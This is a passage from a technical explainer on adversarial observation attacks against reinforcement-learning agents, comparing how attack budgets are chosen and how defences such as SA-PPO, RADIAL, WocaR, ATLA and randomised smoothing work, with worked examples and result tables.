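| Thigh joint velocity | 3579.6 | 3484.2 | 3373.2 | 2895.7 |
| Leg joint velocity | 3561.0 | 3472.8 | 3342.9 | 2896.6 |
| Foot joint velocity | 3580.4 | 2966.1 | 2523.7 | 1744.4 |

At a noise level of 0.4, the return ranges from 414.6 with noise on the torso's angular velocity to 3583.8 with noise on its angle. The latter is no worse than the return without noise. Which entries are most sensitive also depends on the noise level. Noise on the foot joint's velocity is among the least harmful at 0.1 but the fourth most harmful at 0.4. An experimenter who measured sensitivity at 0.1 and scaled each entry's budget to match would therefore get the proportions wrong for larger attacks.

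Chen and colleagues do not say whether they added the noise before or after normalising. If they added it before, part of the spread in the results reflects the units. If they added it after, the result is more troubling, because normalising then gives the entries a similar spread of values without making errors in them equally harmful. The test also covers only one agent and positive offsets, so the same agent might cope badly with a torso angle reported 0.4 too low. And an l_∞ attacker can change all 11 entries at once, choosing a new sign for each change at every step.

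### The same agents at four budgets

Chen and colleagues then attacked four kinds of agent at four l_∞ budgets. They tested undefended PPO, SA-PPO (the version that searches for harmful observations during training), ATLA-PPO (which trains against a learned attacker) and WocaR-PPO (which trains on an estimate of its own worst-case return). They trained each kind with four random seeds.

The table gives the lowest mean discounted return on HalfCheetah, with γ = 0.99, across four attackers: random noise, the critic attack, the MAD attack and PA-AD. PA-AD is a learned attacker that picks a harmful action and then looks for a false state that makes the agent take it.

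| Agent | No attack | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no defence | 421.5 | 336.7 | 168.0 | 100.3 | 22.3 |
| SA-PPO | 349.4 | 348.8 | 348.0 | 339.7 | 337.8 |
| ATLA-PPO | 345.7 | 313.1 | 243.7 | 173.8 | 86.6 |
| WocaR-PPO | 331.4 | 324.8 | 322.6 | 300.9 | 287.0 |

Undefended PPO beats two of the three defended agents, ATLA and WocaR, at a budget of 0.05, but comes last at 0.10. A reader who saw only the results at 0.05 could conclude that ATLA and WocaR are worse than no defence, while one who saw only the results at 0.10 could conclude that all three defences work.

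Both results follow from the shape of the robustness curves. Undefended PPO starts at least 72 points ahead of the others but loses return much faster as the budget grows. If the curves are linear between the tested budgets, SA-PPO overtakes it at about 0.043, WocaR at 0.054 and ATLA at 0.062. All three crossings fall within a range of 0.02, which is smaller than the difference between the customary budgets for Hopper and Walker2d. The customary HalfCheetah budget of 0.15 is well above all three, so a table of results at that budget alone would not show that undefended PPO is the better agent against weak attacks.

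The ranking at a budget of 0.05 is uncertain because PPO leads WocaR by 12 points and its return has a standard deviation of 48. At 0.10, WocaR leads by 155 points.

As on Atari, the ranking of the defences also changes with the budget. On Hopper, WocaR has the highest attacked return of the four at a budget of 0.05 (266.7), but at 0.20 it drops to 116.2, slightly below ATLA and far below SA-PPO's 228.0.

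One return here rises with the budget, as in some of the Atari tests. WocaR's return on HalfCheetah under PA-AD rises from 324.8 at 0.05 to 328.4 at 0.10, so PA-AD probably failed to find a stronger attack at 0.10 (or the difference is sampling noise). Experimenters can reduce this problem with little extra compute by taking each attacker they trained at a small budget and testing it at larger budgets too, since the larger ball contains every false state in the smaller one.

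### Budgets fitted to a tolerated loss

Chen and colleagues instead base the budget on how far an attacker can move each entry before a given agent loses more than a tolerated amount β of discounted return. This gives every entry a separate budget in every state, because the same error does more harm when a robot is about to fall than when it is stable. They call the resulting set of false states PD-NUUS.

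1. Choose β, for example 20 points of discounted return.
2. Run the agent without attacks and record the states it visits. A second network estimates the advantage of each action, meaning how much better it is than the agent's average action in that state.
3. For every entry i in a state s, estimate how the harm grows as the entry moves. One number, g_i, gives the rate at which harm starts to build up, and another, M_i, gives how quickly that rate increases.
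4. Set the entry's budget to r_i(s) = (κ − |g_i(s)|) / M_i(s), where κ is a single number for the whole agent, calculated from β and the recorded states.
5. Test the agent with an attacker who may move entry i by at most r_i(s), recalculating the budgets at every step.
6. Compare the largest loss that any of the attackers causes with β.

The formula in step 4 solves an optimisation problem. Chen and colleagues maximise the sum of the budgets, averaged over the recorded states, subject to

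average of Σ (½ M_i r_i² + |g_i| r_i) ≤ (1 − γ)β.

The left-hand side estimates the harm per step. With γ = 0.99 and β = 20, the right-hand side is 0.2. At the optimum, a small increase in any entry's budget would add the same estimated harm per unit of budget, and κ is that rate. If κ = 0.3, an entry with g = 0.1 and M = 2 gets a budget of 0.1, while a less sensitive one with g = 0.05 and M = 0.5 gets 0.5.

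The exact loss is hard to compute because an attack changes which states the agent visits. It equals −1/(1 − γ) times the average advantage of the actions taken under attack, averaged over the states the agent reaches under attack, which nobody knows in advance. Chen and colleagues use the recorded states instead and add a penalty for attacks that greatly change the agent's action probabilities. Without this penalty the method fails. On Hopper with β = 40, undefended PPO then lost 241.4 points, nearly all of its return of 269.2.

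They tested the method on three robots with four kinds of agent and four values of β, 48 settings in all. The largest loss stayed within β in 37 of them (77%) and exceeded it by no more than a quarter in another four. Failures were most common at the largest β, where 5 of the 12 settings exceeded it.

Counting successes this way makes the method look slightly better than it is, because a loss far below β also counts as a success. On Walker2d, the largest losses differed by about a factor of ten under the same nominal tolerance of β = 40. They were 12.3 for ATLA, 50.0 for WocaR, 105.6 for undefended PPO and 128.3 for SA-PPO.

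Chen and colleagues set the penalty's weight separately for each agent and robot, and the result can depend heavily on that weight. For WocaR on Hopper with β = 40, a weight of 0.2 gave a loss of 21.7 and a weight of 0.15 gave 189.0. They also proved an upper limit on how far the loss can exceed β, but it is too loose to be useful. Even if no action were ever more than one point better or worse than average, the limit at their largest weight, 0.25, would be almost 2 million points, for agents with returns of a few hundred.

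Discounting is a bigger weakness. With γ = 0.99, a reward 200 steps into an episode counts for 13% of its value and one after 300 steps for 5%, so an attack that makes a robot fall late in the episode reduces the discounted return only slightly. On Hopper with β = 40, PA-AD reduced SA-PPO's discounted return by 29.7 points, or 12%, which is within the tolerance, but the undiscounted return fell by 63%, from 3,203 to 1,198. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest using average reward instead. Until someone does that, β does not limit the loss in undiscounted return, which is what most results tables report.

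Fitted budgets also make defences harder to compare. In the same Hopper test, undefended PPO kept an undiscounted return of 2,490, more than any defended agent, but it faced a weaker attack. SA-PPO's fitted budgets were larger than the other agents' for nearly every entry, because it tolerates larger errors. Ranking the agents by return under attack would therefore penalise SA-PPO for being robust.

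Under this method, the fair way to compare two agents is by their budgets, which is simple only if one agent's budgets are larger for every entry. If one agent tolerates more error in height and the other more in angular velocity, ranking them requires weighing the two errors against each other. Chen and colleagues' objective adds the budgets up, which again assumes that one unit means the same in every entry. Their method seems more useful for finding where a particular agent is weak than for deciding which of two defences is better.

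### Attacks that leave the task solvable

A budget so large that no defence can help also hinders training, because an agent that always fails gets no useful feedback. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a narrow bridge. In open ground, an attacker can hide almost everything and the agent can still recover, but the same attack on the bridge makes crossing almost impossible, however long the agent trains. If another route is only slightly worse, the agent should learn to take it. If the bridge is the only route, the attack has to be weaker there, so a single fixed strength cannot suit both places.

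Their solution is to limit an attack by what a well-adapted agent could still achieve. An attack is α-reward-preserving for state s and action a if the best policy against that attack has a value of at least

Q_worst + α(Q_clean − Q_worst).

Q_clean is the best achievable value without an attack, and Q_worst is the best achievable value against the strongest attacker. If Q_clean is 100, Q_worst is 20 and α is 0.3, an attack is allowed only if some policy could still achieve a value of at least 44 under it.

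The choice of α determines how cautious the trained agent becomes. Apart from a correction term, a safer action becomes preferable when its gain under the worst attack exceeds α/(1 − α) times its loss when there is no attack. At α = 0.3 this ratio is about 0.43, so a detour that loses 10 points in normal conditions is worthwhile if it gains more than 4.3 points under the worst attack. The worst case has more influence than normal conditions when α is below 0.5, and less when α is above 0.5.

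Schott and colleagues illustrate this in a small grid world with one goal and several cells that end the episode with a penalty. The attacker changes where the agent's moves lead, though the definition also covers changes to what the agent observes. Planning against the full attack produced an agent so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal. With α = 0.3, the agent reached the goal.

For larger tasks, nobody can calculate the best policy against every attack. Schott and colleagues therefore choose the direction and size of each perturbation separately, and train a network to estimate the agent's expected return at each size. They report that agents trained with intermediate values of α withstood a wide range of attack sizes and kept their clean performance. These agents did better than agents trained at one fixed size or at random sizes.

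This is a training method, but the definition avoids one problem with fitted budgets. Chen and colleagues' limit depends on how much the tested agent loses, so a fragile agent gets a gentler test. Schott and colleagues base theirs on the best possible agent, so in principle it would be the same for every defence. In practice, researchers have to use a learned estimate in place of that ideal agent, and two groups would probably learn different ones.

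### Four ways to report the result

The HalfCheetah results illustrate how much the choice of reporting rule matters. The first row below uses one fixed ε. The second gives the budget at which an agent has lost 40 points of discounted return, and the third gives the budget at which its return has fallen to 300. The values in the second and third rows are approximate because they rely on linear interpolation between the tested budgets.

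| Reporting rule | PPO, no defence | SA-PPO | ATLA-PPO | WocaR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return at ε = 0.05 | 336.7 | 348.8 | 313.1 | 324.8 |
| ε at a loss of 40 | 0.024 | above 0.20 | 0.055 | 0.18 |
| ε at a return of 300 | 0.061 | above 0.20 | 0.059 | 0.15 |

Testing at one fixed ε takes the least work, and it gives every defence the same attack as long as the agents share one set of normalising statistics. But the result holds only at that budget, and the rule favours defences trained for it. Zhang and colleagues gradually raised SA-PPO's training budget to the value they used in the test, which is reasonable if the attacker's limit is known. If it is not, the result may reflect each group's choice of training budget more than the quality of its defence.

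A robustness curve contains the information behind all three rows of the table. It takes more computation, because experimenters normally have to train a new attacker for each agent and budget. Chen and colleagues trained each PA-AD attacker for a million steps. At that rate, a curve with four points takes 4 million steps per agent, twice as many as they used to train the agent. The experimenter also has to state whether the curve follows one trained agent or a defence retrained at every budget, since the two curves measure different things.

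Reporting ε at a fixed loss reduces the curve to one number and, unlike PD-NUUS, keeps the shape of the attack the same for every agent. But it ignores each agent's clean return. Undefended PPO has the smallest ε at a loss of 40, although its return at that point is still about 380, higher than any defended agent's clean return. An agent that collects almost no reward could never lose 40 points, so it would look perfectly robust. Setting a minimum acceptable return instead, as in the last row, avoids this problem, and PPO and ATLA are then practically level. The choice of 300 is arbitrary unless the task gives a reason for it, such as the speed a robot must maintain to be useful.

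The fourth rule ties ε to measured sensor error, so it is the only one of the four that reflects how large an error the agent will actually meet. If a joint sensor is accurate to half a degree (0.0087 radians) and the joint's angle has a standard deviation of 0.2 radians, its normalised budget is about 0.044. A velocity sensor with an error of 0.3 radians per second and a standard deviation of 2 has a budget of 0.15. The budgets then differ between entries for a physical reason, and every defence is tested against the same errors in the same units.

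But this rule suits faulty sensors better than hostile attackers. Zhang and colleagues cite both sensor noise and attackers who intercept the signal as reasons for their work, and an attacker who can rewrite the signal need not stay within the sensor's accuracy. Even for ordinary errors, the rule is pessimistic in assuming that they all point in the most harmful direction at once, which rarely happens. It also overlooks larger errors, since a sensor can fail outright.

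Simulated robots have no physical sensors to measure. A robustness curve with shared normalising statistics is the best of the four options for comparing defences on them, and the budget at which return falls to a stated minimum summarises the curve reasonably well. On a real robot, the measured sensor error shows which part of the curve matters most.

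## How the main single-agent defences work

An agent can fail under an observation attack for two reasons. Its network may react sharply to tiny changes in the input, or its policy may leave no room for error, even if the network is smooth. Zhang and colleagues isolated the second weakness in 2021 with a small grid world containing a goal and several traps. They calculated the best policy exactly and stored one action per cell, without a neural network. An attacker who could replace the agent's true cell with a neighbouring one in its observations still repeatedly led it into a trap, and the agent never reached the goal.

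The usual baselines address different weaknesses. The state-adversarial regulariser and RADIAL address weaknesses in the network, ATLA mainly addresses those in the policy, and WocaR addresses both. Randomised smoothing adds noise to the observations and yields a guarantee about the return.

### Bounds on what a network can output

The regulariser, RADIAL and WocaR all use guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs. The simplest way to compute these bounds is to pass intervals through the network layer by layer. Suppose a unit in the first layer computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1, the true inputs are 0.5 and 0.2, and an l_∞ attacker can move each by 0.1. The unit's value is 1.4. The attacker can shift it by at most 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, so it lies between 0.9 and 1.9. Most networks then apply ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Applying ReLU to both ends of an interval gives the ends of the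 new interval. The new intervals are the inputs to the next layer, and the process repeats up to the output.

This method, interval bound propagation, takes little computation, but its bounds can be loose because it ignores how units depend on each other. If two units both equal x, their difference is always zero, but when x is between 0.4 and 0.6, interval propagation bounds the difference only between −0.2 and 0.2. Tighter forms of convex relaxation keep track of such dependencies. They enclose each ReLU between straight lines and so bound the output by linear functions of the original inputs, in which the two copies of x cancel. Zhang and colleagues report that an efficient relaxation takes only a constant factor more computation than running the network normally.

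Bounds on an agent's action values can prove that an attack cannot change its action at a given step. Suppose a DQN agent values braking at 2.0 and accelerating at 1.6, and no permitted observation moves either value by more than 0.15. Braking is then worth at least 1.85 and accelerating at most 1.75, so the agent brakes whatever the attacker does. If each value can move by 0.45, braking may fall to 1.55 and accelerating may rise to 2.05, so the bounds no longer guarantee that the agent brakes. When both values can move by the same amount, the guarantee holds only if that amount is less than half the gap between them, which is 0.2 here.

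A certificate can fail even when no attack exists, because the bounds may be loose and there may be no single observation that pushes both values to their extremes at once. A successful certificate guarantees only that the action stays the same, not that it is a good action.

*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) describes CARRL, which uses such bounds while the agent runs to pick the action with the highest guaranteed value. If the value of braking could fall by 0.45, to 1.55, and the value of accelerating by only 0.02, to 1.58, CARRL would accelerate. The baselines below instead use bounds during training to make the network less sensitive.

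### The state-adversarial regulariser

The penalty in SA-PPO and SA-DQN rests on a theorem about how much return an attack can cost. Zhang and colleagues derived the following bound for every state s:

V(s) − V_attacked(s) ≤ α × max over all states s and all ŝ in B(s) of D_TV(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)).

V_attacked is the value under the strongest attacker, and D_TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If an attack changes the probabilities of two actions from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.6, 0.4), the distance is 0.1. The constant α is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²]R_max, where R_max is the largest absolute reward. An attacker who can barely change the action probabilities can do only limited damage.

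Andam and colleagues corrected this constant to 2R_max/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99, the correction only raises α from 19,802R_max to 20,000R_max. Both values make the bound too loose to predict anything about a real agent. At this discount factor, two policies can differ in value by at most 200R_max, so the bound is informative only when the distance stays below 0.01. The theorem gives a reason to penalise changes in the action, but the evidence that the penalty works comes from experiments.

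With continuous actions, PPO usually draws each action from a bell curve with mean μ(s) and a covariance Σ that is the same in every state. Total variation is awkward to compute here, so Zhang and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, because D_TV is at most √(D_KL/2). For these bell curves, the penalty in state s becomes

½ max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)).

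Training sums this penalty over the states in the agent's recorded episodes, multiplies the sum by the regularisation weight λ and adds the result to PPO's ordinary loss. For a single action, the penalty is half the squared shift in the mean, with the shift measured in standard deviations of the agent's action distribution. A shift of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.02 if the standard deviation is 0.5, and a penalty of 0.5 if the standard deviation is 0.1. The same λ therefore penalises a given shift more when the agent explores less.

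Plain gradient ascent can't find the worst ŝ if it starts at the true observation, because the penalty is at its minimum of zero there and the gradient is also zero. Zhang and colleagues tried two solutions. The first adds random noise to the gradient steps. It finds a harmful observation but perhaps not the worst one, so it can understate the penalty. The second uses convex relaxation to compute an upper bound on the penalty. Lowering that bound also limits the true penalty, but a loose bound makes the agent suppress changes that no attacker could cause.

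For DQN, whose preferred action is a*, the penalty in state s is

max{ max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c },

where c is a small positive number. In the braking example, movements of 0.15 give 1.75 − 1.85 = −0.10. If c is 0.05, the penalty is then stuck at −0.05 and training leaves these values alone. Movements of 0.45 give 2.05 − 1.55 = 0.50, and training pushes the bounds apart until the preferred action is safe by a margin of c.

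The penalty weights every state equally. A slight change in steering matters little on an open road and a great deal beside a cliff, but the penalty is the same in both cases. It also has a trivial solution, because an agent that ignores its observations never changes its action and so has zero penalty. Only the ordinary reward term discourages that solution, so the choice of λ matters a great deal.

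### RADIAL

Oikarinen and colleagues train their agents on a weighted average of two losses,

κL_nominal + (1 − κ)L_adv,

where L_nominal is the ordinary loss and κ lies between 0 and 1. Apart from the overall scale, this is the same as adding L_adv with a regularisation weight of λ = (1 − κ)/κ, so κ = 0.8 corresponds to λ = 0.25. The name RADIAL covers two quite different versions of L_adv, one for PPO and one for DQN and A3C.

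For PPO, L_adv is an upper bound on the loss that any permitted attacker could produce. PPO multiplies the ratio between an action's new and old probability by the action's advantage A (how much better it was than average). RADIAL replaces the new probability with the worst value that the output bounds allow:

L_adv = −E[min(r̂A, clip(r̂, 1 − η, 1 + η)A)], with r̂ = π̂(a|s)/π_old(a|s).

Here π̂ is the lower bound on the action's probability if A is positive or zero and the upper bound if A is negative, and η is the width of PPO's clip. Suppose an action with A = 2 had probability 0.5 when the agent took it and still has that probability. The ordinary loss is −2. If an attacker might reduce the probability to 0.3, r̂ is 0.6 and L_adv is −1.2. If A is −2 instead and an attacker might raise the probability to 0.7, the loss goes from 2 to 2.8. Training therefore raises the lower bound for good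 actions and reduces the upper bound for bad ones.

For DQN, L_adv penalises overlap between the value range of the action a that the agent took and the ranges of worse actions y:

L_adv = E[Σ_y D(y) × max(0, Q_upper(s, y) − Q_lower(s, a) + ½D(y))], with D(y) = max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, y)).

If the agent took the braking action, D is 0.4. When each value can move by 0.15, the second factor is 1.75 − 1.85 + 0.2 = 0.1, so the penalty is 0.04 even though the choice is already safe. The penalty is zero only when each value can move by at most 0.1. When each can move by 0.45, the second factor is 0.7 and the penalty is 0.28. Because RADIAL multiplies by D, it hardly penalises confusion between two actions of nearly equal value, whereas SA-DQN penalises it as much as any other confusion.

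The version for A3C replaces the values with quantities from the policy network. Oikarinen and colleagues also tried the upper-bound loss for DQN and A3C but found that the overlap penalty worked better. The overlap penalty does not suit continuous actions because there is no finite list of alternatives to compare.

RADIAL takes its states from episodes without an attack. An attacked agent may drift into other states, where the advantages are different and the loss is of little use for predicting what happens. Andam and colleagues showed that the PPO loss, suitably scaled, does limit the fall in return if one adds a total variation term that RADIAL lacks, similar to the one behind the state-adversarial regulariser.

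### WocaR

A smoother network does not necessarily choose a safer route. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, give the example of an agent that walks home past a bomb. Without an attack, the agent gets home whether it walks beside the bomb or well away from it. Under attack, a very small change of direction is fatal on the route beside the bomb, but a penalty on such changes gives the agent little reason to prefer the other route.

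WocaR therefore learns a worst-case value for each action. It satisfies

Q_wc(s, a) = E[R(s, a) + γ min over a′ in A_adv(s′) of Q_wc(s′, a′)],

where A_adv(s′) contains every action that an attacker could cause in the next state by showing the agent a permitted false observation. Suppose the reward is 1 and γ is 0.99. If the only action an attacker can cause next has a worst-case value of 5, the current action is worth 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. If the attacker could also cause an action worth −10, it is worth −8.9. The agent learns to avoid the approach to the bomb because the danger at the next step lowers the value of the current one.

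A_adv can't be listed exactly for a large network, so Liang and colleagues use output bounds, which overestimate the set. In theory, this makes the value estimate a lower bound on the true worst-case value, but a neural network learns the estimate from samples, so it can be too high or too low. In their tests on two robots, the learned value rose and fell with the actual return under PA-AD, but on a different scale because training had rescaled the rewards. The estimate is useful for identifying fragile actions during training, but it can't certify the agent's worst-case performance.

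WocaR minimises a loss with three parts:

L = L_RL + λ_wst L_wst + λ_reg L_reg.

L_RL is the ordinary loss of PPO or DQN. L_wst is minus the average over recorded states of Σ_a π(a|s)Q_wc(s, a), so it favours actions that stay good under attack. (The versions for PPO and DQN adapt this general form to each algorithm.) The third part is

L_reg = average over s of w(s) × max over ŝ in B(s) of Dist(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)),

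where Dist can be the KL divergence and w(s) is the gap between the highest and lowest action value in s. In Pong, this weight is high when the ball is close to the agent's paddle and low when the choice of action makes no difference.

The original WocaR therefore already contains the state-adversarial regulariser, with an extra weight for important states. When Liang and colleagues removed the extra weight on HalfCheetah, or the whole regulariser on Hopper, the agent became less robust. Adding the weight to SA-PPO also helped.

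Andam and colleagues use the name WocaR-RL for the worst-case part alone and treat the regulariser as an addition. Their "WocaR-RL + SA" is closer to the method Liang and colleagues proposed in 2022, although it lacks the importance weights. A weak result for their plain WocaR-RL is therefore not evidence against the 2022 method.

### The price of bounds and weights

These three defences need extra computation but no extra experience from the environment. On the same hardware, Liang and colleagues trained DQN agents for 6 million Atari frames in about 35 hours with SA-DQN, 17 with RADIAL and 18 with WocaR. When Andam and colleagues trained PPO agents on simulated robots for 2 million steps, the state-adversarial regulariser was instead the fastest, at 2.2 hours, compared with 2.4 for RADIAL and 2.5 for their reduced WocaR. The type of bound and the size of the network probably affect training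 time more than the penalty itself does. Oikarinen and colleagues chose interval propagation for its speed and claim that training with RADIAL takes 2 to 10 times less computation than with the earlier method.

Tuning adds more computation. Trying six values of λ takes six training runs for the regulariser or RADIAL, but trying every combination of six values for each of WocaR's two weights takes 36. Andam and colleagues note that using a fixed weight amounts to solving a constrained problem, maximising the agent's clean return while keeping its worst-case return above some limit, with a fixed penalty for violations. The right penalty depends on the scale of the rewards and on how robust the agent already is. If an agent trained with a λ copied from another task performs badly, the defence itself may therefore not be at fault.

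### ATLA and its PA-AD variant

ATLA, short for alternating training with learned adversaries, uses an actual attacker instead of bounds. It rests on the observation that once the agent's policy is fixed, attacking it is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. The attacker's action is the false state ŝ, its reward is the negative of the agent's, and the environment it faces moves from s to s′ with probability

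Σ_a π(a|ŝ) p(s′|s, a).

The best policy for this problem is the strongest attack on the agent. Neural networks only approximate that policy, so a learned attacker is strong but not guaranteed to be the strongest. It doesn't need gradients from the agent's network, because it can treat the agent as part of the environment.

Zhang and colleagues train the two networks in turns, roughly aiming at max over π of min over ν of E[Σ γᵗrₜ], where ν is the attacker's policy:

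1. Freeze the agent and let the attacker practise on it. The attacker's network outputs a perturbation Δ, and the program moves s + Δ back into the ball if it lies outside.
2. Freeze the attacker and train the agent on the false observations, with its ordinary reward.
3. Go back to the first step, so that the attacker can adapt to the new agent.

In the second step, the same observation can come from several true states, so the agent may not be able to choose well from its current observation alone. Earlier observations and actions help narrow down the possibilities. An agent that was in one corner a moment ago cannot now be in the opposite one, whatever the attacker reports. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the agent an LSTM, a type of network with a memory, and found this agent more robust than one without it. In their grid world, a policy that used the history could cope with the attacker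 that had trapped the original agent.

If a table compares ATLA with an LSTM to SA-PPO without one, part of the difference may come from the LSTM's memory. ATLA can also include a smoothness penalty like SA-PPO's, so the name "ATLA", like "WocaR", does not fully identify a method.

The main drawback is the extra experience required. According to Liang and colleagues, training the attacker doubles both the number of samples and the computation. The agent may also learn to withstand the attacker it trains against and little else. On Walker2d, the agent that Liang and colleagues trained with the PA-AD variant learned to hop on one leg, which they interpret as a possible sign of overfitting to one attacker. Their WocaR agent lowered its body instead.

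A learned attacker works poorly when observations are large. For a stack of four Atari frames, it has to choose 28,224 numbers at every step. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) makes the task smaller by splitting the attacker into a director and an actor. The director learns by reinforcement learning in which direction to push the agent's action probabilities, which on Atari means choosing at most 18 numbers, one per action. The actor, which isn't trained, uses the agent's network to search the perturbation ball for the observation that pushes the probabilities furthest in that direction.

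In Pong, the director might try to make the agent move its paddle down, and the actor would look for pixel changes that make this more likely. The director's reward is the negative of the agent's return, so the director can plan ahead and steer the agent into a bad position over several steps.

Sun and colleagues proved that at least one strongest attack always pushes as far as the budget allows, so an attacker limited to such attacks is no weaker in principle. The proof assumes that the actor finds the furthest point, but in practice it relies on approximate search. PA-AD also needs access to the agent's network, which the defender has during training. The defence called PA-ATLA replaces ATLA's attacker with PA-AD.

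### Randomised smoothing

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, start from a different threat model. The attacker has one l_2 budget B for the whole episode,

√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + …) ≤ B,

where δₜ is the perturbation at step t, and can spend it all on the few steps that matter most. The defence adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of every observation before the policy receives it. The smoothed policy takes action a in state s with the probability that π, given s plus noise, chooses a. A small perturbation disappears into the noise, so it can change this probability only slightly.

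The certificate concerns the total return, not the individual actions. Suppose the smoothed agent reaches a certain return with probability p when nobody attacks it. Under any attack within the budget, it still reaches that return with a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If p = 0.95 and B = σ, the guarantee is Φ(1.645 − 1), or about 74%. Doubling the budget reduces it to 36%. Repeating the calculation for many levels of return gives a lower limit on the average return.

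The formula looks like the one for image classifiers, but the proof is harder because an attacker in a game can watch how the agent reacts, learn something about the noise, and use it to choose the next perturbation. Kumar and colleagues proved that a guarantee that holds against a simple attacker, who spends the entire budget on a single entry of the first observation, also holds against one who adapts in this way. They also constructed a task in which the guarantee is exact, so improving it would require some knowledge of the task or the policy.

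Certifying the return directly has a clear advantage over certifying each action, because a certificate on the return still holds when an attacker changes actions that hardly matter, such as those a Pong agent takes while the ball is far away. Step-by-step certificates fail if an attacker can change even one such action. In Pong and in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, smoothed agents had a higher guaranteed average return than undefended agents achieved under a practical attack.

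But the budget is hard to compare with the usual Atari budgets. An attacker who can change each pixel by 1/255 can make a change of l_2 length 0.33 per frame, or 0.33 × √1,000 ≈ 10.4 over 1,000 frames. With noise of σ = 0.2 on pixels between 0 and 1, B/σ would be about 52 and the guarantee practically zero. Lowering the ratio to 1 would take σ = 10.4, which would make the picture unrecognisable. A meaningful certificate for a smoothed agent therefore covers a much smaller total change than this attacker can make over a long game.

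Smoothing works with any policy and adds almost no computation while the agent plays. Certification takes more computation because the experimenter must estimate p from many episodes and allow for sampling error. Li and colleagues also describe CROP, a 2022 method that averages the action values instead, Q̃(s, a) = E[Q(s + noise, a)], and certifies a single step from the gap between the two highest averages.

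### Recent certificates on return

In their own work, Li and colleagues certify a measure that penalises unreliable returns:

(1/β) log E[exp(β × return)], with β below zero.

For small β, the measure is roughly the mean return plus β/2 times the variance. An agent with a mean return of 10 and a variance of 4 scores about 9.2 at β = −0.4. As β approaches zero, the measure approaches the mean return.

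Certifying a smoothed policy means finding the worst score among all distributions of episodes close enough to the distribution without an attack. This replaces an intractable search over perturbations with a small convex problem, which is solved using sampled episodes and a 99% confidence limit. For an l_1 budget ε over the whole episode, "close enough" means a total variation distance of at most 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1, which is 0.38 at ε = σ.

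They derive this limit by assuming that the attacker perturbs only the initial state. A real attacker could spread the budget over the episode, but the lemma of Kumar and colleagues appears to cover this case, because it shows that spreading the budget gives the attacker no advantage in the worst case.

In their experiments on Lunar Lander, a task in which the agent lands a spacecraft, agents trained to avoid risk generally got better certificates, particularly at larger budgets. The certified values improved as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8 because the agents had become too cautious.

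A machine-maintenance task suggests why. The agent observes how worn a machine is and repairs it once the wear passes a threshold. Risk-averse agents repair earlier, so a badly worn machine is further above their threshold and a false reading is less likely to prevent the repair. If they repair much too early, the cost of unnecessary repairs outweighs the benefit.

The certificates weaken quickly as the budget grows. The noise in Lunar Lander had a standard deviation of 0.05, so an l_1 budget of 0.2 already allows a total variation distance of 0.95 out of a possible 1. Li and colleagues report budgets up to 1. Most budgets in that range permit almost any distribution of episodes, so the certified value depends more on the worst possible returns than on how the policy behaves.

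### What each defence assumes

The first four defences all use the ball B(s) in training, so the experimenter must choose ε before training starts. Smoothing needs a noise level instead, and the same trained agent then has a guarantee for every B. The guarantee also requires weaker assumptions about the environment. Later events can depend on the whole history, so the environment can include other decision-makers as long as nobody attacks their observations. But the guarantee applies only if the environment is the same as when the experimenter estimated p.

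The table lists what each method assumes in its original form. "Stationary" means that the rules for how actions lead to states and rewards do not change over time.

| Defence | One decision-maker | ε known in training | Only observations perturbed | Stationary environment | Use of the agent's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-adversarial regulariser | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None in the penalty |
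| RADIAL | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sets the action values or advantages |
| WocaR | Yes | Yes | Yes, though an extension covers actions | Yes | Sets the worst-case value |
| ATLA and PA-ATLA | Yes, plus the attacker | Yes | Yes | Yes, apart from the attacker | The attacker receives its negative |
| Smoothing certificate | No, if the others' observations are clean | No, but σ is fixed | Yes | No, but the same as in certification | Defines the return to certify |

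## Combining single-agent defences and testing them against strong attackers

In 2021, Oikarinen and colleagues tested RADIAL on Walker2d with the MAD attack, which searches for the false observation that changes the agent's action most. At a budget of 0.075, the agent's return fell only from 5252 to 4475. In 2026, Andam and colleagues trained RADIAL agents on the same robot, and their learned attackers cut the return to 543 at a smaller budget of 0.05. On Hopper, at a budget of 0.075, the 2021 agent kept a return of 3252 and the 2026 agent kept 859. The 2026 agents had about half as much training, which may explain some of the difference, but much of RADIAL's apparent robustness in 2021 probably came from a weak attack.

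Like PGD, MAD treats each step separately. Sun and colleagues illustrate this weakness with an agent near a trap. A short-sighted attacker only stops the agent from making its best move, while an attacker who plans ahead leads it into the trap.

MAD is also a lenient test of the state-adversarial regulariser, because the regulariser penalises the same quantity that MAD maximises. A good score against MAD shows that training kept this quantity low, but it is weak evidence of robustness to attackers with a different objective.

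### How learned attackers find weaknesses

In a Robust Sarsa (RS) attack, the attacker watches the trained agent play and learns its own estimate of Q, the value of the agent's actions, with a penalty that keeps the estimate stable under small changes. At each step, it uses the gradient of this estimate to search for a false observation that makes the agent choose a low-value action. Q includes later rewards, so RS accounts for an action's later effects, but it assumes that the agent will act normally from the next step on.

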